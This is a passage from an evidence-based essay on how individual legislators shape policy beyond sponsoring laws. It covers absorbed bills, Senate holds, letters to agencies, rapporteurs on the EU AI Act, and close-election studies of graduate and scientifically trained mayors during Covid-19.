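In the 1960s Abraham Ribicoff, a junior senator, introduced a car safety bill that did not advance in the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, wanted a new issue to champion. He introduced his own bill with much of Ribicoff's wording, and it became the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Counting laws by sponsor credits only Magnuson for the act.

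In LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson summarize their search of two decades of bills. Using methods like those that detect plagiarism, they looked for complete bills that had become law inside other bills from the same Congress. About half of all the bills that became law did so inside other bills. Counting these bills doubled the number of members with at least one success, and many more of the successful members were ordinary members or in the minority. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, 2019) also found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

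*Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* (Volden, Wiseman and colleagues) extended the search to 30 years and found that more bills now become law inside other measures than alone. Party leaders and committee chairs take many of the few opportunities to pass a separate bill. Chairs also sponsor the must-pass bills by convention, so a junior member can get provisions into law during a term without being the sponsor of any law.

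Don Bacon of Nebraska, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, introduced 59 bills in 2023–25. None became law on its own, but Volden and Wiseman identified 11 whose text largely ended up in other laws. Several of these concerned nuclear forces, including one on the risks of the Sentinel programme to build new land-based missiles. Bacon had the second-highest score among House Republicans. Joaquin Castro of Texas, a Democrat in the minority, also had no bills become law on their own, but Congress incorporated ten of them into other laws, and he had the sixth-highest score in the whole House.

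Volden, Wiseman and colleagues found that the members who get bills absorbed are largely the same ones who pass bills alone, so counting absorbed bills does not show that most apparently unsuccessful members are succeeding. Scores that included absorbed bills had a correlation with scores that left them out of 0.89 in the 2021–23 House and 0.97 in the Senate. In 2023–25, all the majority-party members with the most absorbed bills, except Bacon, chaired a committee or subcommittee.

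These findings are compatible with those of Casas and colleagues. Many more members have at least one success when researchers count absorbed bills, but the members near the top mostly stay there. A typical newcomer may get one provision into law, rather than none, by having a bill absorbed into another.

Matching text also has limits as evidence of influence. The centre's software splits each text into overlapping five-word sequences and measures how many two texts share. A match doesn't show that the earlier bill caused the later provision, because an agency or interest group may have given the same draft to several offices. The method can also miss influence. Jeremy Gelman (2025) traced the ideas in seven landmark laws and found that about 15% entered so late that nobody could identify a sponsor. A Niskanen Center essay argues that the most effective lawmakers are those who decide what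 goes into a large package, and that even the revised scores do not fully count this work.

In *Crediting Invisible Work*, Eatough and Preece (2024) built a broader measure that includes cosponsored bills and floor amendments. Capitol Hill staff once voted Sheila Jackson Lee of Texas the biggest "showhorse" in Congress, and none of the 41 bills she sponsored in 2007–08 became law. But five of her amendments became law, as did text from her bills in two cases and 64 bills of which she was an original cosponsor. The 64 cosponsored bills are weak evidence of her influence, since signing a colleague's bill takes almost no effort. Eatough and Preece partly allow for this by giving common activities less weight.

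A political scientist who spent a year working in Congress recalls in *Legislation and Perception Changes in Congressional Bills* that offices often had to choose between getting traceable credit for a policy and getting it passed. A member who mainly wants the policy can offer the credit to a committee chair in exchange for help. An ordinary politician who needs to show voters a record may be less willing to do this.

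### State legislatures

In *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2024) calculated similar scores for members of 97 state chambers. The data include more than 80,300 scores from 1993 to 2018, according to the Batten School's *How Effective are America's State Legislators?*. The majority party had more influence over lawmaking, and minority members therefore had less, in states where the parties were further apart, where the majority was more united and where control of the chamber was more competitive.

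Procedural rules also affect which members succeed. Howard and Provins (2026), in *Legislative Effectiveness and Institutional Design*, split the scores by stage and found that procedures create different opportunities for each party, rather than consistently helping the majority or the minority.

Lollis and Makse studied how evenly legislative success is spread among a chamber's members, in a paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*. Success was spread more evenly in smaller chambers and in those that limit how many bills each member may introduce. Leaders' formal powers made no clear difference, which is surprising given how tightly leaders control the agenda in places like New York. But for the most important bills, success was highly concentrated among a few legislators. A new state legislator is likely to pass something, but average success rates overstate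 her chance of passing a major law on pandemics or AI.

Prior experience is a poor predictor of which members will be among those few. Hansen and Treul (2025) found that state legislators who had been local officials were no more effective than those who had never held office before. Lawyers were more effective than other occupational groups, and state senators were more effective if they had first served in the lower house.

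### Is it the position or the person?

Committee chairs score much higher than other members, but the scores don't show how much of this comes from the post, because parties may choose chairs who were already good at passing bills. The benchmark doesn't solve this problem, because it compares chairs with other members and so counts any talent that helped them get the post as an effect of the post.

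To rule out lasting differences in talent as an explanation, Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler compare each member with the same member at other times. In *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016), they looked at federal spending in members' districts before and after the members gained or lost committee posts. Seats on important committees brought little extra money. Chairs of the Appropriations subcommittees brought in more, but only from programmes that their own subcommittee oversaw. Their later paper on legislation also found that influence lies mainly with the chairs.

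So holding the chair matters, and ordinary committee membership may be worth less than candidates hope. Becoming chair of a full House committee often takes a decade or more, and the member's party must then hold the majority. A donor who expects a candidate to gain a chair's influence has to multiply the value of that influence by the chance that the candidate stays in the House that long, and by the chance that the party holds the majority then.

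There is also evidence that talent matters. Volden and Wiseman (2018) found that effective House members remained effective after moving to the Senate, where they had to start again with new colleagues and rules. First-term records also predict later ones. Eleanor Holmes Norton, who represents Washington, DC and can't vote on the final passage of bills, exceeded expectations in all 17 of her Congresses up to 2025, in both the majority and the minority.

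But a member who succeeds persistently may not achieve much more than her replacement would. Many of Norton's bills concern the District of Columbia, and more than 70% of Tokuda's dealt with Hawaii. Another person in either seat would probably have introduced many of the same bills, though perhaps with less skill. Likewise, any chair of the Appropriations Committee would have sponsored the emergency spending laws that Lowey did. A member's score probably overstates her individual effect most when her seat or post determines which bills she sponsors. It should be a better guide for a member who works on a neglected subject she chose herself, such as the risk of a laboratory accident.

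### Private members' bills in Britain

The UK House of Commons sets aside 13 Fridays in a normal session for private members' bills, which backbenchers can introduce, and a random ballot picks 20 members whose bills get priority. Several hundred enter, so each member, new or veteran, has roughly a one in twenty chance. Only about the first seven drawn can count on a full day's debate. Other members can introduce bills too, but theirs rarely get debated.

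In most sessions since 2010, between 5 and 15 of the one or two hundred private members' bills have become law. The number that became law reached 24 in 2022–23. Government departments drafted many of the successful bills and handed them to backbenchers, so some would probably have passed in another form anyway.

An opponent can kill a bill by talking until time runs out, unless at least 100 members vote to end the debate. If the House has not reached a bill by 2.30 on a Friday afternoon, a single member can stop it that day by shouting "object". A bill that involves significant public spending also needs a motion that only a minister can propose, so this route is better suited to a new legal duty that costs little than to vaccine stockpiles.

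In June 2018 Christopher Chope, a Conservative, shouted "object" and blocked a bill by Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat, that would have made it a crime to take photographs up someone's skirt. After a public outcry, the government introduced its own version, which became law in February 2019. David Steel's bill to legalize abortion also needed the government's help. Steel, a 28-year-old Liberal who had been in the Commons for just over a year, came third in the 1966 ballot. Ministers were officially neutral but gave his bill extra time, without which opponents would probably have talked it out.

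Members of the House of Lords can also introduce such bills. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced one to create an AI regulator. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed that month when the prime minister called an election.

### Rapporteurs and the EU AI Act

A member of the European Parliament can have more influence over a major law by becoming its rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's position. The political groups on a committee bid for these posts with points based on each group's size, and the winning group picks one of its members. The rapporteur negotiates the draft with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other groups, and later leads the Parliament's team in talks with the national governments. Seniority helps, but a new member with relevant expertise can get an important proposal.

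Brazil's lower house has rapporteurs too, and Rey (2025) calculated effectiveness scores for both them and bill sponsors. Members of well-organized cross-party groups scored higher. The public security groups helped their members in both roles, and the agribusiness groups helped theirs as rapporteurs, partly by getting sympathetic members into key positions. Loosely organized groups made no difference, which suggests that a few scattered legislators with a shared concern would gain little from forming one.

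The EU AI Act had two lead rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal in his first term. The Commission's April 2021 proposal mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and set no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Parliament's June 2023 version, which passed by 499 votes to 28, added such duties, including one to assess and reduce risks.

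That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Benifei and Tudorache's team insisted on binding rules, and the December 2023 deal included them. Developers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Parliament gave up more on facial recognition. It had voted to ban all live use in public places, but the final law lets the police use it in some cases.

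A first-term member of the US House would be very unlikely to get a comparable role in a law of this size. It is less clear how much the law would have differed under other rapporteurs. The national governments had already included general-purpose AI in their own draft in December 2022, and ChatGPT, released a week earlier, soon made it hard for any negotiator to leave the subject out. Another pair would probably have proposed some rules for these models, but they might have accepted codes of conduct when three of the largest member states insisted on them.

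## What can one member do without passing a law?

Most members who care about catastrophic risks will rarely have their own bill close to passage. They can still delay what other people want, question the agencies that carry out the laws, get instructions written into budget documents and try to interest their colleagues. A member can start most of these alone, but policy will change only if somebody else responds.

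### Holds in the Senate

Senators often place a hold, or notice of objection, by writing to their party's leader. The majority leader doesn't have to honour it. The Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate* (2017) explains that leaders usually do, because ignoring a hold can lead to a filibuster that uses up scarce floor time. Leaders are more likely to ignore a hold if the bill is very important to them and they have the 60 votes needed to end debate.

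Holds are most effective against minor bills that nobody will spend days of floor time on, which includes most bills on pandemic prevention. A champion can lose such a bill to one colleague's objection, but an informed senator can also stop a harmful bill that would otherwise pass without debate. In July 2023, Ron Wyden of Oregon gave notice that he would object to a bill requiring online services to report certain drug offences to the attorney general, according to the U.S. Senate's *Notice of Intent to Object to Proceeding*. The bill did not become law in that Congress, but most bills don't, so his objection may not have been the reason.

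It is hard to know how often holds succeed. Since 2011, senators have been supposed to publish their holds within two days of session, but only 34 notices appeared in 2015 and 2016. The Congressional Research Service warns against treating such counts as a measure of all holds, since a senator can also object by phone or in conversation.

### Tommy Tuberville and the military promotions

In February 2023 Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, placed a hold on all promotions of generals and admirals. He was protesting a new Pentagon policy that gave service members paid time off and travel money to get abortions. His office wrote in *Tuberville Maintains Pentagon Nomination Hold, DoD Fails to Provide Answers* that he was keeping a pledge he had made to the defense secretary two months earlier.

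The Senate normally approves military promotions in large groups by unanimous consent. Without it, each officer needs a separate vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Holds on Nominations* (2023), the majority leader files a motion to end debate, and the Senate waits two days of session before voting on it. Up to two hours of debate follow, and then the Senate votes on the officer. If each of the two votes takes 15 minutes, one promotion can use two and a half hours of floor time. For 425 officers, that is about 1,060 hours, or 133 eight-hour days with no other business. Tuberville could make approving all the promotions too slow, but he could not have defeated any of them, because a simple majority was enough to end debate on each one.

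On 5 December, almost ten months after he began, Tuberville lifted his holds on all nominees except those for four-star rank. The Senate approved about 425 promotions at once, according to PBS's *Sen. Tommy Tuberville says he's ending his blockade of most military nominations* (2023). He released the last 11 nominees later that month. WPR's *Sen. Tuberville drops remaining holds on senior military promotions* reports that he had won no policy concessions when he released the first group. "We didn't get the win that we wanted," he told reporters, as quoted in The New York Sun's *Tuberville Announces End to Military Promotions Blockade, With Key Exceptions*. The abortion policy stayed in place until the new Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

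The Biden administration could have ended Tuberville's hold by giving up its abortion policy, but it cared about the policy, and giving in would have encouraged other senators to try the same thing. The hold also hurt people his party wanted to help. Defense One's *Hundreds of promotions approved after Tuberville drops hold* (2023) describes a military increasingly short of people in its most senior jobs, and senators of both parties pressed him to stop. Another Alabama Republican would probably have opposed the policy too, but without holding up hundreds of officers. Compared with that replacement, Tuberville greatly affected the officers but barely changed abortion policy.

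A narrower demand can work better. In July 2020 Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, held up more than 1,100 military promotions. She asked only that the defense secretary confirm he would not block the promotion of Alexander Vindman, an officer who had testified in President Trump's first impeachment. She lifted the hold within weeks, after the Pentagon showed that the secretary had approved the promotion. By then Vindman had already announced his retirement. A senator worried about laboratory accidents might use a hold to get an overdue safety report, but would have much less chance of forcing the government to close a laboratory.

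Holds on nominees have also weakened. In 2025 the Senate changed its rules to let a majority approve most nominees in groups without unanimous consent, although doc.surf's *Senate hold* notes exceptions for judges and the cabinet. The change did not cover holds on bills.

House members have never had a comparable tool. In March 2020 Thomas Massie of Kentucky tried to force a recorded vote on a $2 trillion Covid relief bill. His colleagues had to travel back to Washington to form a quorum, and the bill passed that day anyway.

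### Letters to federal agencies

Laws often leave details to agencies, and any member of Congress can write to an agency about those details without asking a committee or party leader. Melinda Ritchie, a political scientist, collected records of more than 100,000 letters, calls, meetings and other contacts between members and ten cabinet departments. Ohio State University's *What U.S. legislators do when they can’t pass laws* (2024) reports that members helped persuade officials to let some towns keep historic street signs that did not meet a visibility rule, and to take the gray wolf off the endangered species list, a decision that a court later overturned.

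Ritchie and You (2019), in *Legislators as Lobbyists*, found that the Department of Labor was more likely to reverse an earlier decision on trade or redistributive policy if a legislator asked it to. Part of the difference may arise because legislators choose to write about cases they think they can win, so a letter on another subject might not work as well.

Ritchie found that agencies respond more to members who have served longer, sit on important committees or belong to the ruling party, and more to groups of members than to individuals. In *Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies*, Kenneth Lowande analysed more than 24,000 requests to 13 agencies from 2007 to 2014 and found that agencies gave priority to policy requests from the majority party. Agencies with more political appointees favoured the president's party and were less responsive to members overall. A new member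 in the minority, with the other party in the White House, is therefore in the weakest position.

Most contacts between members and agencies concern help for constituents rather than policy. Judge-Lord, Grimmer and Powell (2022), in *The Effects of Shifting Priorities and Capacity on Policy Work*, assembled 487,890 requests that members made to agencies between 2007 and 2018. More than 80% were on behalf of constituents, for example about a delayed benefit or a grant application. Comparing the same member's dealings with the same agency over time, they found that becoming a committee chair increased contacts by 24% and raised the share that concerned policy by seven percentage points. New members did less constituent work and less policy work, partly because they had to hire staff and set up an office.

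Letters are not much of an alternative for members who are bad at passing bills. A Center for Effective Lawmaking working paper on more than 33,000 contacts with the Department of Agriculture found that the members who wrote most often, and with the widest range of colleagues, were generally the effective lawmakers.

But few members write about any particular rule, so a champion could add something by writing. Brookings' *Member comments* examined letters about 35 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2007 and 2017. The average member had a 5% chance of sending a substantive letter about a given rule. If the same held for a rule on dangerous pathogens, there would be a 95% chance that the replacement wouldn't have written. However, 5% of the 535 members is about 27, so somebody else might well have made the same point. Members also commented after the agency had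 drafted each rule, and an agency may be reluctant to change a draft much after putting so much work into it. A member who knows the subject could do more by contacting officials before they write the draft.

Researchers disagree about why members write to agencies. In the EPA study, the members most opposed to a rule were about three percentage points more likely to comment than those who agreed with it. In *Who Polices the Administrative State?*, Lowande (2018) used about 50,000 contacts with 16 agencies to study how members responded when the agencies' political leanings changed between George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In his summary for LegBranch (2018), he reports that a member had about a 36% chance of contacting a given agency in each Congress, and that this chance stayed almost the same when the agency's politics moved further from the member's. Committee roles, district interests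 and poorly performing programmes mattered more. Lowande suspects that members are less partisan when few people are watching. The EPA's rules are unusually contentious, so his result is probably the better guide to routine work on vaccines or nuclear safety.

An agency can also ignore a letter. By March 2017, two months into President Trump's first term, Democrats had listed 107 unanswered letters, according to POGO's *Congressional Letters to Agencies Going Unanswered*. Charles Grassley, a senior Republican, was complaining publicly about his own unanswered letters. The administration had initially told agencies to ignore requests from Democrats, and members of both parties condemned that instruction.

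A member's attempt to influence a pending decision can give opponents grounds to challenge the decision in court, even if no other rule prohibits the attempt (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In the late 1960s William Natcher, who chaired the House subcommittee on Washington, DC's budget, held back money for the city's subway until officials agreed to build a bridge. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that approval of the bridge would be invalid if his pressure had influenced it, and the bridge was never built.

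### Hearings, subpoenas and reports

Committee chairs choose the subject of a hearing and most of the witnesses, while an ordinary House member usually gets five minutes to ask questions. The member can use that time to get an official's answer on the record, but can't make the committee pursue it.

Subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, are harder for one member to obtain. The House and Senate give the power to committees, which either vote on each subpoena or let the chair issue it. A minority member can propose one, but the majority can vote it down. Courts treat a subpoena as an act of the whole chamber, and enforcing it usually takes a contempt vote by that chamber or a lawsuit in its name. In 2017 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, have no authority to conduct oversight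 unless a chamber or committee delegates it to them.

Even a chair's subpoena can take years to enforce. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

Hearings seem to matter most when Congress could follow them with a law. Brian Feinstein compiled more than 14,000 instances of possible agency misconduct or poor performance for *Congress in the Administrative State*. He found that committees were most likely to hold hearings when the views of Congress, the committee and the agency made a new law a credible threat. A lone member worried about how an agency handles dangerous viruses can't credibly threaten to pass one.

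Party politics also affects committee investigations. A study of the years from 1898 to 2014, cited by LegBranch, linked divided control of the House and presidency to 44 extra days of investigations. *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald 2023) tracked the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles public health, from 1969 to 2018. The committee's oversight of agencies fell substantially from the late 1980s, as its hearings focused more on the merits of policies. A champion on that committee could take up much of this neglected oversight if the chair allowed it.

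A member can also ask Congress to order a report from an agency, usually by adding the requirement to a must-pass bill. Such requirements cost little and rarely meet opposition, but agencies often send the reports late or fill them with generalities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, puts requests from committee leaders ahead of those from ordinary members.

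Somebody then has to read the report and notice what is missing. In another Center for Effective Lawmaking working paper, Fong, Lowande and Rauh matched congressional employment records with attendance at oversight training. They concluded that oversight skills are generally not valuable enough outside Congress for many staff to acquire them without subsidies. A champion could improve oversight substantially by paying for that training and keeping the people who receive it.

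### Instructions in budget reports

Each year the appropriations committees publish a report with each spending bill, explaining how they expect agencies to use the money. Suppose Adams, the House member in the earlier examples, wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to publish a plan for monitoring sewage for new viruses. In the spring she sends a proposed sentence for the report to the subcommittee that funds health agencies. If the subcommittee's leaders and staff accept it, they can add it to the report without a separate vote. The House and Senate may then confirm or change it in a joint statement on the final bill.

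Instructions that appear only in a committee report do not legally bind an agency, as the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). Agencies usually follow them anyway, because the subcommittee that wrote them will also decide the agency's next budget. A president can override that incentive, as George W. Bush tried to do in 2008 when he told agencies to disregard spending projects that appeared only in reports.

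An instruction without money may not achieve much. Since 1996 Congress had barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention funds to promote gun control, and the agency had largely stopped studying gun violence. The statement accompanying the March 2018 spending law noted that the CDC had the authority to do such research, but Congress did not provide dedicated money until December 2019, when it gave the CDC and the National Institutes of Health a combined $25 million.

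This is still one of the easier routes for a junior member with a specific and uncontroversial request. The reports generally don't list who asked for each sentence, so it is hard to measure how much any member achieves this way. Another person in Adams's seat could also submit requests, but would be unlikely to ask for this sentence unless an advocate suggested it.

### Do colleagues follow one member's lead?

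A member can give speeches, question witnesses and talk to reporters about a neglected danger. The effect on voters is the easiest to demonstrate. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators who sent constituents letters with randomly chosen content. Constituents often adopted their legislator's stated position, even when the letter gave little justification for it.

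Getting national attention is harder. In a paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking's series, Kistner and colleagues classified about 5 million tweets and 2.5 million Facebook posts by members of Congress and found that partisan and negative messages got more engagement than others. A member who wants support from both parties for pandemic prevention may have to accept less publicity.

Legislators also have more bills than they can study, so they may copy the vote of a colleague they trust, which political scientists call cue-taking. In older surveys, members attributed between 40% and 75% of their votes to cue-taking. But people tend to befriend those they already agree with, so similar votes don't show that one legislator influenced the other.

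Adam Zelizer avoided this problem with two experiments in a state legislature, published as *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019). Legislators there mostly shared office suites with one or two colleagues. A staff member briefed many of the participating legislators, each on a few randomly chosen bills about veterans, and Zelizer checked whether their suitemates became more likely to cosponsor those bills. Because the briefings were assigned at random, existing agreement between suitemates could not explain a difference.

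His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), reports results for 2,080 legislator-bill pairs. Without any briefing, legislators cosponsored about 10% of the bills. A briefing raised the rate by 4.5 percentage points, and having an officemate who had been briefed raised it by 3.5 points. So for every ten legislators who signed on because of a briefing, about eight of their officemates followed. The 3.5-point estimate has a standard error of 1.6, so the true effect could be quite small or nearly twice as large.

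Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, reports that the effect on officemates was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and only 0.3 points for bills that failed in committee. Officemates also began to sign on later in the session than the legislators who had received briefings. The officemates seem to have looked for guidance only when they were about to need it. Most bills die in committee, so this kind of influence would come too late to save them.

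A speech about AI would probably achieve less, because helping veterans is popular with both parties and cosponsoring a bill requires almost nothing of a legislator. The officemates had also mostly chosen one another, and none shared a suite with a member of the other party. Zelizer cites a study of Congress that used the random assignment of office space and found no sign that neighbours influenced each other, so being nearby may not be enough without friendship or trust.

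In Congress, expertise seems to attract followers. *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (Fong 2020) studied members who joined a new committee mid-term. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with these members began voting with them more often on the new committee's subjects. The members' personalities and friendships had not changed, so their new position or knowledge probably explains the shift. A champion will therefore probably influence existing allies rather than the whole chamber, particularly from a seat on a relevant committee.

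### Committees and backbench pressure in Britain

Select committees in the House of Commons examine the work of government departments. They can hold inquiries and publish recommendations. The government is expected to reply within two months but doesn't have to follow them. *Selective Influence* (Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, 2011) tracked the recommendations of seven committees from 1997 to 2010. The government accepted about 40%, and a similar share were eventually put into practice. Even among recommendations for significant policy changes, about a third succeeded.

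Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since committees sometimes recommend what a department is already planning. But the count leaves out changes that ministers and officials made earlier because they expected a committee to question them. Russell and Benton's interviewees described this fear of exposure as an important form of influence. A committee usually has about 11 members and tries to agree on its reports, so one member can claim only part of the credit. The chair can probably claim the most, having more say over the choice of inquiries and getting more press attention.

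Backbenchers also change bills by threatening to rebel. Russell and colleagues traced more than 4,000 proposed amendments to 12 government bills. Ministers had formally proposed nearly all the amendments that passed, but many of the important ones responded to demands that other members had made earlier in the debates. Counting only who proposed the successful amendments therefore understates Parliament's influence.

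A dispute over gambling machines shows how this can happen. In October 2018 the government said it would cut the maximum stake from £100 to £2, but not for another year. Tracey Crouch, the minister responsible, resigned over the delay, and dozens of members, including Conservatives, backed an amendment to bring the date forward. In November, before the Commons could vote on the amendment, ministers moved the cut to April 2019. The members who forced the change never had to vote against their party, so a study of rebellions in the voting records would miss what they did.

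## Does a member's knowledge change what the member does?

A new member has many ways to influence policy but little time, so her effect depends heavily on what she chooses to work on. People who want to elect informed candidates assume that a member who understands pandemics or AI will choose differently from whoever would otherwise hold the seat. Few researchers have tested this assumption on legislators, and those who have mostly found small differences or none. The largest effects come from studies of mayors during the Covid-19 pandemic.

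### Scientists in the House of Commons

Scientific training should affect politicians' votes most clearly when the subject is science and parties let members vote freely. This was the case for some of the votes on the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, which allowed scientists to be licensed for more kinds of work on human embryos and banned or restricted some other techniques. Goodwin (*Political Science?*, 2015) compared how MPs with and without scientific training voted on the act and found no clear difference after allowing for party.

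*Stacking Parliament with scientists isn't the only way to improve policy*, an article in The Conversation, describes a study of 20 votes. The study counted MPs as scientific if they had a degree in a scientific or technical subject, including medicine, or had worked in such a field. Of the 649 MPs who could vote, 54 qualified. These 54 were no more likely than their colleagues to oppose restrictions on research, to turn up for the votes or to side with a minority of their own party.

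The scientists may still have had influence. MPs with scientific training had already examined the draft law at unusual length in committee, and other MPs may have followed the committee's advice. If so, the two groups voted alike partly because the scientists had persuaded the rest. Party loyalty also affects free votes. Raymond and Worth note in *Explaining voting behaviour on free votes* that MPs tend to divide along party lines even when they are free to vote as they like.

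Private members' bills are a better guide to what MPs choose to work on. Myers and Coffé (2021), in *MPs with both an educational and occupational background in STEM*, studied those from the 2015–17 Parliament. MPs with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were no more likely than others to propose at least one bill on these subjects. But MPs who had both a degree and a job in these fields devoted 35% of their proposals to them, compared with 25% for MPs without that background. The comparison controlled for party, age, parliamentary experience and several other differences.

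The gap appeared among the bills' co-sponsors, not among the MPs who presented them. Myers and Coffé suggest that MPs without scientific training may have recruited trained colleagues as co-sponsors to make their bills look more expert. If so, other MPs valued the expertise, but it put few new subjects on the agenda.

Women with a scientific degree had a 72% chance of proposing at least one scientific bill, compared with 30% for men with one. Most of the bills (38 of 58) concerned the life sciences, mainly health care, and 13% of the women had worked in that field, compared with 3% of the men. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that MPs propose bills on subjects they know, and that training in some other science makes little difference. A former vaccine researcher might therefore be more likely than a former engineer to champion pandemic prevention.

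### How a close-election comparison works

Researchers have studied mayors to find out whether a politician's knowledge saves lives, because they can compare death rates between towns. Richer and larger towns tend to choose different kinds of mayors, and they may also have different hospitals and outbreaks, so researchers use a close-election comparison, the method Lee and colleagues applied to parties.

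Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini (2025), in *The Demographic Impact of Leadership*, used one to study Italy. They began with 2,545 towns where one of the top two candidates for mayor had a university degree and the other did not. For each town they subtracted the non-graduate's share of the vote from the graduate's, so a positive margin means that the graduate won. They then fitted one curve relating deaths to the margin in towns with positive margins, and a separate curve in towns with negative margins. Where the two curves reach a margin of zero, they estimate the deaths in a town with a tied vote, first with the graduate in office and then with the non-graduate:

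**effect = expected deaths at a tie if the graduate governs − expected deaths at a tie if the non-graduate governs**

The method depends on luck deciding the closest races. It roughly compares a politician with the likely replacement, who in these races is the narrow loser. However, it estimates only an average effect over many close races, not the effect of any particular mayor.

Very few elections are nearly tied, so researchers have to include less close ones and rely on the curves. One of the main Italian estimates uses races with margins of up to 23 percentage points, such as 61% to 38%. A narrower range would make the towns more comparable, but the estimate would be less precise because it would use fewer towns.

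Researchers can partly check whether chance decided the close races. In Italy, towns with graduate mayors had about the same death rates as other towns in early 2020, before the pandemic arrived. Graduates also didn't win an unusually large number of the closest races, as they might have if the results had been manipulated.

The US House does less well on such checks. Caughey and Sekhon (2011), in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, found that narrow winners of House races between 1942 and 2008 had more money and experience than narrow losers and were more often incumbents. The differences were even larger in the closest races. Other researchers looked for the same pattern in American state and mayoral elections and in nine other countries, and did not find it. The House may be an exception, but Lee and colleagues' results come from House elections, so they deserve some caution.

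### Graduate mayors in Italy

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Italian mayors could restrict movement, require masks, close public spaces and tell residents how to avoid infection. Mattioli and colleagues estimated each town's excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond what a model based on earlier years predicted. About 72% of towns had excess deaths during the first wave, from 11 March to 5 May 2020. Having a graduate as mayor cut a town's probability of having excess deaths by 15.5 percentage points, or 22%, with a standard error of 7.1 points. It also cut the excess death rate by 60.3 per 100,000 residents, or 65%.

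Mattioli and colleagues found no significant effect in the second wave, from September 2020 to May 2021. They suggest that a mayor's judgement mattered most when nobody knew what to do, and less once national and regional governments had taken over. That is plausible, but the second-wave estimate, a reduction of 26 deaths per 100,000 with a standard error of 57, is too imprecise to confirm it. The true effect could easily have been as large as in the first wave.

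A 65% reduction is also surprisingly large. Italy went into a national lockdown on 9 March, two days before the period began, so all mayors were working under the same strict rules. Their choices in late February and early March may have mattered more, because people who die of Covid-19 usually do so several weeks after infection. But they had very little time then to make such a difference. In a town of about 3,000 residents, the median in the study, the estimated effect is fewer than two deaths.

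Geography may also have affected the result, but it probably does not explain it. The towns that narrowly elected graduates were 13 percentage points less likely to be in the north-west, which includes Bergamo, the province with the sharpest rise in deaths. Mattioli and colleagues attribute this to chance, which is reasonable since they tested dozens of characteristics, but a chance imbalance can still distort a result. When they controlled for the towns' characteristics, however, the estimated effect grew to 73 deaths per 100,000.

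They also calculate that Italy would have had 20,000 fewer excess deaths in the first wave if the 53% of towns with non-graduate mayors had been run by people with the traits of graduate mayors. This calculation applies an estimate from close races to all those towns, including those where the race was not close.

### Scientifically trained mayors in Brazil

In a similar study, *When Science Strikes Back*, Dos Passos and Cubillos (2023) compared Brazilian mayors with and without a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They defined this background as a degree in one of these subjects and at least six months' work in such a field. Doctors did not count. Most of the mayors who qualified were civil or agroforestry engineers, so any benefit would have to come from a general habit of using evidence rather than from knowledge of viruses.

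The main sample has 98 municipalities where a scientifically trained candidate came first or second in 2016. In the preferred estimate, which uses only 35 of them, a scientifically trained mayor reduced Covid-19 deaths by 103 per 100,000 residents between March and November 2020. The table compares this with the Italian results.

| Study | Outcome per 100,000 residents | Estimated effect | Standard error | Average |
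|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattioli and colleagues, first wave | Excess deaths | −60.3 | 28.6 | 93.4 |
| Mattioli and colleagues, second wave | Excess deaths | −25.8 | 57.0 | 91.0 |
| Dos Passos and Cubillos | Covid-19 deaths | −103.1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |

The estimated reduction in deaths in Brazil is larger than the average death rate in the sample. This is a warning sign, although it is possible if municipalities with nearly tied races had unusually many deaths. In the simple averages, municipalities with scientifically trained mayors had more deaths than the others (95 versus 80 per 100,000). The result therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curves near a margin of zero, where there are very few municipalities. It loses statistical significance when the sample includes only races with margins below about 3 points, or when it extends to margins of about 15 points.

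Dos Passos and Cubillos attribute the lives saved to stricter policies, such as requiring masks. But one of their estimates implies that a scientifically trained mayor raised the probability of restricting public transport by 116 percentage points, which is impossible. A straight line fitted to 31 towns can produce a figure like that. The study is at best weak evidence that scientific training helps, and almost no evidence of how much it helps.

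### Why the published effects are probably too large

In a small study, an effect is statistically significant only if the estimate is large. The standard error in the Brazilian study was 39.9, so a reduction had to exceed about 78 deaths per 100,000 (1.96 × 39.9), or 90% of the average death rate, to be significant. If the true reduction were 10 deaths per 100,000, the estimate would have been significant only if chance had exaggerated it almost eightfold. Researchers and journals prefer significant results, so people are most likely to read the exaggerated estimates.

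Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, found signs of this problem across political science. They collected 45 studies from three leading journals. Most of the studies were too small to detect anything but large effects, and about three times as many main results fell just above the threshold for significance as just below it. When Stommes and colleagues reanalysed the data with current methods, the estimated effects hardly changed but were less certain than the original studies had reported.

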